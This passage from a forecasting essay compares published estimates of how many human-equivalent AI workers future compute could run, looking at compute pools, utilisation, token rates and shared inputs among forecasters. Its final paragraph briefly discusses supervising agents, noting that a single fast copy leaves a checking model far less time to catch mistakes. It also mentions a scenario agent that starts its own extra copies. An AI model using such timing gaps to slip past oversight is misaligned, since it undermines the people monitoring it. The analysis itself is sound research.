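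The larger pool is mostly due to the estimates using different dates, and hardware has grown faster than Karnofsky's date implies. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do around 70 training runs as large as GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027, or about 700 in the same 90 to 100 days. At Davidson's running cost, the Atlanta site could run about 21 million copies of GPT-4 and the Wisconsin site about 210 million.

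If the largest site keeps growing tenfold every two years, it will reach Karnofsky's pool in about 2030, six years before his date. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that factories could make enough chips by then for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, close to Karnofsky's 10^30. But there may not be enough electricity to run them. *Counting AGIs*, by Stewart Hunter and Taylor, extends Epoch AI's projections and estimates that limited electricity would delay the first run above 10^30 FLOP until about 2034.

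### Compute pools and running costs side by side

Some estimates use the chips' rated speed, and others use the speed the chips achieve. Comparing a rated speed from one estimate with an achieved speed from another gives a false difference, usually of two- to tenfold.

| Estimate | Compute pool, FLOP/s | Part that runs workers | Running cost, FLOP/s | What the pool measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
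| Davidson, 2023 | 3 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^18 | 10^13 | Speed achieved in training |
| Steinhardt, 2030 | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^14 | Speed achieved in training |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 3 × 10^20 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^13 | Speed achieved in inference |
| Dean, early 2027 | 7 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^14 | Rated 16-bit speed |
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | 9 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^13 | Rated 16-bit speed |
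| *Counting AGIs*, brain method, 2030 | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 | 10^15 | Speed achieved in training |
| Karnofsky, about 2036 | 3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^22 | 10^14 | Speed achieved in training |

Karnofsky's pool looks 3.4 times as large as Aschenbrenner's, but Karnofsky uses the chips' achieved speed and Aschenbrenner uses their rated speed. If Aschenbrenner's chips achieved 40% of their rated speed in training, the true ratio would be over 8. Davidson also uses achieved speed, so comparing that estimate with Karnofsky's doesn't require this correction.

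The estimates of computation per worker are less consistent than they look. Epoch AI's would be only 2 × 10^13 for an eight-hour worker, but that covers a third of a day's computation, while Aschenbrenner's 6 × 10^13 covers a whole day's. Aschenbrenner's figure is based on the chips' rated speed, so it includes the time they spend idle or waiting for memory. It also assumes that a person thinks very slowly. At 10 tokens a second it would be 3 × 10^14, about 34 times Davidson's estimate for GPT-4, because the price implies that OpenAI's chips achieved only 3% of their rated speed.

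In Dean's row, the model is large enough to need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each human-equivalent at 10 tokens a second, but dividing the chips' rated 16-bit speed by the number of human-equivalents gives 6 × 10^13. The second figure is lower because Dean runs the copies at 4-bit precision, where the chips are faster than their 16-bit rating. The 2 × 10^14 figure is therefore the one to use for judging how demanding his model is, while 6 × 10^13 is useful only for predicting how many copies a given number of H100-equivalents would run under his assumptions.

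### Which inputs vary most

The next table ranks the inputs by how much the main estimates of each one vary. It leaves out the brain-based running costs, and also the flat-cost and rising-cost methods in *Counting AGIs*, because both imply implausible models.

| Input | Lowest value | Highest value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute pool, FLOP/s | 3 × 10^18 (Davidson) | 3 × 10^22 (Karnofsky) | 10,000 |
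| Human token rate, per second | 1.16 (typing, in *Counting AGIs*) | 94 (Epoch AI) | 80 |
| Speed multiple, for counts of copies | 1 | 50 (AI 2027) | 50 |
| FLOP per token | 5 × 10^11 (GPT-5) | 2 × 10^13 (Dean) | 40 |
| Utilisation | 3% (implied by Aschenbrenner's price) | 86% (Dean) | 30 |
| Share given to workers | 6% (Dean) | 100% (training-budget method) | 17 |
| Hours worked per day | 8 | 24 | 3 |

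Of the inputs, the compute pool varies most, mainly because the estimates are for different years. Aschenbrenner and Dean both wrote about 2027, and their pools differ by only a third. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Aschenbrenner's estimate rises from 100 million human-equivalents in 2027 to "a civilization of billions" by the end of the decade, as his projected fleet grows from tens of millions of chips to hundreds of millions.

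The year also affects how much computing power each copy needs. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that, each year for five years, better algorithms more than tripled the number of models a given set of chips could run. In its example, three years' worth of such progress turns 10 million digital workers into about 270 million with no new chips. Dean expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, so hardware and algorithms together could multiply the number of copies of a model of fixed ability about tenfold each year. A forecast for 2029 could then be 100 times as high as one for 2027 with equally optimistic assumptions, though companies would probably use much of the gain for better models.

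Among estimates for the same date, the share of compute given to workers matters most. It also depends less on technology than any other input, because the company decides it. Estimates based on training budgets give workers all of the cluster that trained the model, which may be only part of the company's fleet. If that cluster is a tenth of the fleet, the workers' share of the fleet is also a tenth. A reader therefore needs to know what each share is a share of before comparing them.

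### How independent the estimates are

Similar numbers from several forecasters count as independent evidence only if their errors are unrelated, and these forecasters borrowed many inputs from one another.

Karnofsky took both of his inputs from Cotra's report, and Davidson based his work on takeoff speeds on the same framework. Steinhardt, Davidson and Aschenbrenner relied on the Chinchilla scaling law, and Dean sized his model with the same square-root rule. Aschenbrenner used Steinhardt's formula for trading copies against speed and cited Davidson and Epoch AI to support his argument about research progress. Stewart Hunter and Taylor took two of their four human token rates from Davidson and Aschenbrenner. Epoch AI and Steinhardt both started from 380 words a minute. The estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain appears in Epoch AI's count, *Counting AGIs* and a footnote to AI 2027.

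Two estimates that share inputs can agree even when both are wrong. If developers spent the same on training but used ten times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla recommends, their models would be about 3.2 times smaller. Davidson's and Steinhardt's counts would then both be too low by the same factor, and would still match as closely as before.

The hardware forecasts also share a source in Epoch AI's research on chips. *Counting AGIs* took its 102 million H100-equivalents for 2030 from Epoch AI. Dean used the same Epoch AI study to check his estimates of what Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta owned, and he extended Epoch AI's trend in chip efficiency. Any apparent consistency between the counts for 2027 and 2030 therefore comes partly from shared data. Epoch AI's later figures for the chips companies bought are a better test of Dean's forecast, because they cover sales made after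 he wrote it.

A figure taken from another source can also lose its uncertainty range. Epoch AI's projection for 2030 ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents. With that whole range, the chip method would give 5 million to 100 million human-equivalents at 10 tokens a second. *Counting AGIs* uses only one fleet size, which gives the equivalent of 26 million.

Aschenbrenner's prices and Dean's memory calculation are much more independent of each other, and they are the pair that differ sixfold on how many tokens a chip can produce. Some of that difference comes from the different chips and models Aschenbrenner and Dean assumed, but it still suggests how far apart two careful estimates can be when neither author borrows the other's method.

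### Which figure to use for which question

How much work AI could do over a period such as a year depends on the token throughput, the human token rate and the length of the period. The number of copies and their speed matter only if running them faster lowers the throughput. Karnofsky's figure is an estimate of total work. He notes that a developer might run fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, and claims only that their total productivity would match that of several hundred million human-like copies. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the frontier AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, many of whom aren't researchers.

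How quickly AI could respond to an attack or finish a project depends on the speed of one copy, not the size of the compute pool, provided that the company can run at least one fast copy. If people think at 10 tokens a second, a problem that takes a person 1,000 hours of unbroken thought would take one of Dean's early-2027 copies about 43 hours. Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers, working at human speed, would need nearly six weeks unless they could divide the problem. Dean expected companies to shift somewhat towards faster copies in 2028, as each extra copy became less useful.

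The number of separate agents matters for tasks such as holding many conversations or searching many computer systems at once. It depends on throughput, how fast each copy writes, and memory, but not on the human token rate.

A copy may not be an agent in the ordinary sense. In AI 2027, each superhuman coder uses about four copies, some of which may be smaller, specialised models doing parts of the task. Agent-3 also decides when to start more copies to get through a bottleneck.

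The number of agents would be a poor basis for estimating the cost of supervising them. Dean assumes that a cheaper model checks about half of the tokens that the other models read and write. Under that rule, a company that replaced 100 slow copies with one copy writing 100 times as fast would have the same amount of text to check, but a hundredth of the time to catch a mistake before the copy took its next step.
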